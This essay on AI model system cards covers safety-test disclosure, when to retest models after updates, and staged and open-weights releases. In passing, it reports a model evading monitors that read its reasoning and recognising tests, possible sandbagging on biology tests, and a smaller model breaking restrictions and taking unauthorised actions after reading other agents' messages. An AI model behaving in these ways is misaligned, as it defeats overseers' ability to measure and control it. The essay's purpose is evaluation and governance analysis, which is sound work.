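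OpenAI's card for GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol shows that a developer can be candid and still leave its argument in doubt. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT‑6.2 Astra was also the first model it released outside the company with a High rating in AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews such cards at length, credits OpenAI for admitting the self-improvement rating and for reporting plainly that resistance to jailbreaks got worse during development. OpenAI responded by changing what the models refuse, which Mowshowitz thinks solved only part of the problem.

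Mowshowitz's more serious criticism is about what the results can prove. GPT‑6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT‑6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that both new models scored about the same as GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he sees similar scores as a sign of losing ground on alignment. He also notes that scores on some biology tests fell slightly and worries the model may have held back, though he doubts that it belongs in the Critical tier.

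The critic has not shown that the model was sandbagging, and a small fall could be due to chance. But the criticism does show that a developer who admits a model often recognises tests should also say how far it has discounted the reassuring results, and whether the release would still be acceptable if they were wrong. This matters less for hacking, because OpenAI already assumes the worst about the models' ability and relies on safeguards. It matters more for biology, because OpenAI argues that the models fall short of the Critical threshold, and a hidden ability would directly undermine that argument.

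### Scores for disclosure

Readers who can't study every card can use indexes that grade developers. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using published material and a company survey. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment because of its broader tests and work with outside testers. The reviewers found that even the fuller safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

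The grades cover conduct as well as disclosure and depend on the judgement of seven experts who chose their own weights. The evidence stops at 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident and the release of Astra. The index is better for finding out what a company has never published than for deciding whether a particular release was safe.

An academic index that measures disclosure more narrowly shows a decline. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in 2025, down from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranks five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the middle, and suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The index also covers matters such as training data and environmental impact, so a good total doesn't guarantee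 good reporting of red-teaming.

Comparing two companies' evidence directly is harder still, because even when laboratories report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*).

Outsiders also have to trust that the developer tested the model it released. Tang (2026) observes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that nobody outside a company can confirm this or check that a published transcript is complete. With open weights, however, anyone can download the model and rerun the tests. For a hosted model, the developer could give auditors a fingerprint of the tested version and let them check it against the version in service.

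Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, such as a working jailbreak or the name of a pathogen. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive information that an evaluation does not depend on, or restricting who can read the riskiest reports. Those reasons do not apply to the number of attempts, the days of access or the result that would have stopped the release.

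### Questions for judging a justification

1. Which of the four arguments does the developer rely on for each danger, and can that argument support this type of release?
2. What result would have delayed or stopped the release, and did the developer set it before testing?
3. Did testers examine both the version people will get and one without refusals? If outsiders will hold the weights, did anyone retrain it?
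4. What money, skill, time and number of attempts did the developer assume an attacker would have?
5. How long did each outside group have, with which version and which filters, and could it publish without the developer's approval?
6. If the developer claims inability, were scores still rising when testing stopped, and how far below the danger level were they?
7. If it relies on safeguards, did attackers adapt, use ordinary accounts and try every route? How much legitimate work did the safeguards block?
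8. If it claims low marginal risk, what did it compare the model with, and did the alternatives get the same tools and retraining? How large is the gap with the best open model of a year ago?
9. If it claims a benefit to defenders, which defenders will get the model, how soon can they act, and who bears the risk until they do?
10. Did the model recognise tests or show signs of holding back, and how did the developer allow for that?
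11. What did the developer leave untested or unpublished, and does it give a reason that fits the omission?
12. Which new fact would make the argument fail, and who is watching for it?

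## When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a model, with the tools, safeguards and users it had at the time. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists seven cards, addenda and updates from 7 October to 5 November 2026. Two of them, 22 days apart, are for GPT‑6 Luna. A developer can't repeat months of expert work at that pace, so it has to decide which earlier results still hold.

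### What makes a result stale

Partnership on AI asks developers to renew their governance after a significant update, meaning one that greatly extends a model's abilities, brings new risks or widens its uses. Its examples are adding video to a text model and connecting a model to live databases. These triggers are sensible, but an update that adds little ability can still weaken a safeguard.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct jump over earlier models. But with the outer biology filters off, an early version rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, unlike GPT‑6 Astra at the same stage. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the filters would probably have protected customers, but the model's own refusals, one of the layers of protection, had almost disappeared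 for these requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. SecureBio got access 22 days before the release and reported its first findings four days later, which left time for a fix and a second test.

The table suggests what to rerun after each kind of change.

| Change | Tests to rerun | Results that may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Harmful and harmless requests, jailbreaks, conduct with tools, and a short set of dangerous tasks | Long expert studies, if the short set shows no clear rise in ability |
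| New tools or modalities | Prompt injection through the new input, refusals in the new medium, and dangerous tasks with the new tools | Knowledge scores and text refusals, if the weights and filters are the same |
| Smaller variant | Refusals, jailbreaks, conduct with tools, and a few dangerous tasks | The larger model's ability scores, as an upper limit |
| Specialised variant | All dangerous-capability tests in its field, and its refusals in every field | Ability scores in unrelated fields, after a spot check |
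| Wider access | Attacks from the new users' position, account checks, and wrongly blocked requests | Ability scores, unless the new users can fine-tune the model or hold its weights |
| New attack method | That method and variations on it, against every version still in service | Ability scores, unless the method also brings out more ability |
| Change in what other models can do | The comparison behind any claim of low marginal risk, and attacks that combine the models | The model's own scores and the tests of its safeguards |

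A developer can more safely carry over a High rating from an earlier model than a finding that the model refuses harmful requests or lacks an ability, because unnecessary safeguards do less harm than missing ones.

A product can change while its model's weights stay the same. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card on 29 September about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and use its existing abilities. Having the same abilities is a good reason to keep Astra's biology scores but not its tool-use results, because an agent that runs all day reads more text from strangers and can do more before anyone checks its work.

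A smaller variant can also make attacks cheaper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that GPT‑6.1 Terra at medium effort performs on par with Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work on a computer, at a tenth of the price per token. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on either model and uses the same number of tokens. An attacker who can afford 100 attempts on Astra has about a 10% chance of at least one success. The same budget covers 1,000 attempts on Terra, which raises the chance to about 63%. A developer that relied on attacks being too expensive would have to recalculate the cost, even if Terra were no more capable than Astra.

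Developers should also retest the old model alongside the new one whenever they change a test or the model that grades it. In September, OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests and published Astra's scores on the new versions, so readers can compare later models with Astra fairly.

### What OpenAI retested and what it carried over

In the GPT‑5.6 update of August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT new versions of Sol and Luna but kept the July versions in its coding tool, Codex, and its office agent, ChatGPT Work. A jailbreak discovered that month would therefore have needed testing on both the July and August versions.

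OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports new tests of harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice and factual errors, and a new assessment of ability in all three fields of the Preparedness Framework. As in July, OpenAI rated the models High in biology and hacking and below High in AI self-improvement. It measured the new versions before giving them the old ratings, so it had support for keeping those ratings.

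The retest also found that some safeguards had got worse. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7% of the previous default model's responses complied with policy, compared with 90.1% of the new Sol's. OpenAI released Sol anyway because a trial with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. It planned to investigate the discrepancy after launch. Sol also did worse on gore and sexual content. For sexual content, OpenAI relied on an additional filter outside the model.

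OpenAI had less support for keeping the July safeguards, a decision it based on the new capability assessment. An unchanged rating shows that a model needs equally strong protection, but not that the old protection still works on it. An activation classifier, for instance, may lose accuracy after an update, as it may after fine-tuning.

The test settings left another gap. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, because most people use that, and its capability tests at the highest. But paying users could make Sol think for longer, and those who did were relying on refusals that OpenAI had measured at the lowest effort.

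OpenAI released GPT‑6 Sol and Luna in September and new versions on 7 October, accompanied by *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The company tested the new versions again on harmful requests (with a separate set for users under 18), images, single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, factual errors, obedience to restrictions and honesty with users.

Terra followed on 26 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers mostly the same topics, along with harmful requests during agent work and a test of whether Terra would take a planted shortcut while struggling with a hard hacking problem. Terra succeeds GPT‑5.6 Terra, but OpenAI attached its results to Astra's card, which makes Astra, the larger model, the point of reference.

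OpenAI tested these models separately instead of assuming they would behave like Astra, and Terra's results, which could not have been learned from Astra's card, justify the extra work. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents* that Terra broke restrictions in nearly 30% of simulated runs. It also took unauthorised actions in 13.75% of cases after coming across messages from other agents.

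Belonging to the same model family is much weaker support for carrying over findings about ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes training both models with methods similar to Astra's. That makes similar strengths likely, but only scores on dangerous tasks can confirm them. OpenAI could apply Astra's Critical rating for hacking to Terra without much risk. To apply the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology, it would need at least a few biology scores from Terra, not just evidence that Terra matches Astra at office work. The October carry-over was therefore well supported where OpenAI reran the tests, but where it relied on the shared family, OpenAI was assuming that the models had similar abilities.

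An addendum can report extensive testing. The one for GPT‑Rosalind‑6, the specialised biology model, includes results for the laboratory tests OpenAI uses to identify High and Critical ability, and has sections on hacking and self-improvement. OpenAI was right to test this model thoroughly, because specialist training is the change most likely to raise a dangerous ability.

OpenAI introduced GPT‑5.1 with new baseline safety scores and described its safeguards as "largely the same" as GPT‑5's. Readers need to know which safeguards differ. The most useful addition to any system card addendum would be a short list of test results carried over from earlier versions, giving for each the version it came from, the reason it still applies and a quick test that would show if it didn't.

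### Staged release as a series of tests

A developer can also plan its retests in advance by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT‑2, a text generator, in 2019. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published the weights in four sizes:

- 124 million parameters on 14 February
- 355 million in May
- 774 million on 20 August
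- the full 1.5 billion on 5 November

Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse of the smaller versions, gave selected researchers early access to larger ones, and studied whether people and software could recognise text the models had generated. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers almost nine months to study the model, but it had two weaknesses as a test. A small model can lack an ability that a larger one has, so harmless use of the 124-million-parameter version was weak evidence about the full model. The developer also doesn't control the timetable. In August, two recent graduates published their own copy of the full-size model, so for about the last 11 weeks OpenAI was withholding a model when people could already download a similar one.

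Developers now mostly stage releases by access rather than model size. They start with vetted users, then open the model to the public, and sometimes release the weights later. GPT‑5.6 went to trusted partners on 26 June 2026 and to everyone on 9 July. OpenAI planned to keep testing during the preview, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the models the same ratings at the wider launch as before. Astra also reached vetted users and the public in steps.

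Thirteen days is enough for partners to find bugs and for staff to repair some jailbreaks, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the plan for general availability on the first day. A stage works as a test only if a bad result can delay the next stage. The developer should therefore write down, before the stage begins, what would cause a delay, because it has less to lose by being strict at that point.

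The evidence needed depends on what the new group of users will be able to do.

| Widening | Evidence that should permit it | What the developer can then learn |
|---|---|---|
| From staff to vetted users | Capability scores with refusals off, trials in which false applicants fail the checks, and staff use with no unexplained serious incident | What the model adds to expert work, and whether approved users drift from their stated purpose |
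| From vetted users to the public | Adaptive attacks that found no cheap universal jailbreak, bans that worked on ordinary test accounts, and acceptable results on harmless requests | What attackers try in practice, and which honest users the safeguards block |
| From hosted access to open weights | A retrained copy that stays below the danger level with room to spare, or a fair comparison showing that the release adds little | How people modify the model, though the developer can no longer act on their copies |

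A good safety record at one release stage may be weak evidence of safety at the next. If a hosted model goes a year without a serious jailbreak, that is due in large part to filters and bans, which won't protect the weights once they are published. The developer therefore still needs to test the retrained copy.

### Using the time before the weights come out

A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights can use the interval to learn what people want from it. If several banned accounts asked for help with the same kind of industrial controller, testers should add that task to their tests of the retrained copy. The interval also gives biologists and security experts time to run slow studies on the exact weights the developer intends to publish, and gives defenders a head start on fixing any software flaws the model finds.

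A quiet interval proves less than it seems to. Suppose serious misuse campaigns would begin about once a month on average, at random times, and the provider would detect every one. The chance of seeing none in t days is

e^(−t/30)

which is about 69% for the 11 days that Moonshot planned between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. It falls to 5% only after 90 days. Real monitors miss some campaigns, which lengthens the wait. An attacker who knows that the weights are coming also has a good reason to stay off the hosted service, where the provider keeps logs.

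Hosted misuse is therefore useful for finding new things to test, but the decision to publish the weights should depend on the retrained copy's test results. If the developer has promised a publication date, it should make that date conditional on those results. Otherwise, if the results are bad, customers will already have made plans that depend on the weights.

### Why open weights reverse the schedule

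A provider that hosts its own model can reasonably leave some testing until after launch. OpenAI's decision to investigate Sol's self-harm result after release made sense only because OpenAI could still change the model. Disclosure can also come after an update. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October.

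A developer releasing open weights has to finish testing before publication, including expensive tests such as malicious fine-tuning and expert review, because later corrections won't reach the copies people have already downloaded. The developer also needs to leave a safety margin when interpreting the results, to allow for attack methods and software that don't exist yet.

Later tests are still worth running. The developer, or anyone else with a copy of the model, can rerun the tests on dangerous tasks when a major new tool for running agents appears. If the score crosses the danger level, the developer can warn software maintainers, DNA suppliers and others who would have to defend against the harm. It can also ask cloud companies to add filters or stop serving the model, and ask download sites to remove the file. These steps will hinder casual misusers, though determined ones will keep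 their copies.

The developer should also replace the old score in the model card with the new one, and use the new score when planning its next release. If a model scored 40 on a dangerous task at launch and scores 60 a year later with better software, a successor that scores 60 at launch may be no more capable than its predecessor is now. The successor may also gain 20 points as the software improves, so before publishing the weights, its developer should decide whether a score of 80 would be acceptable.
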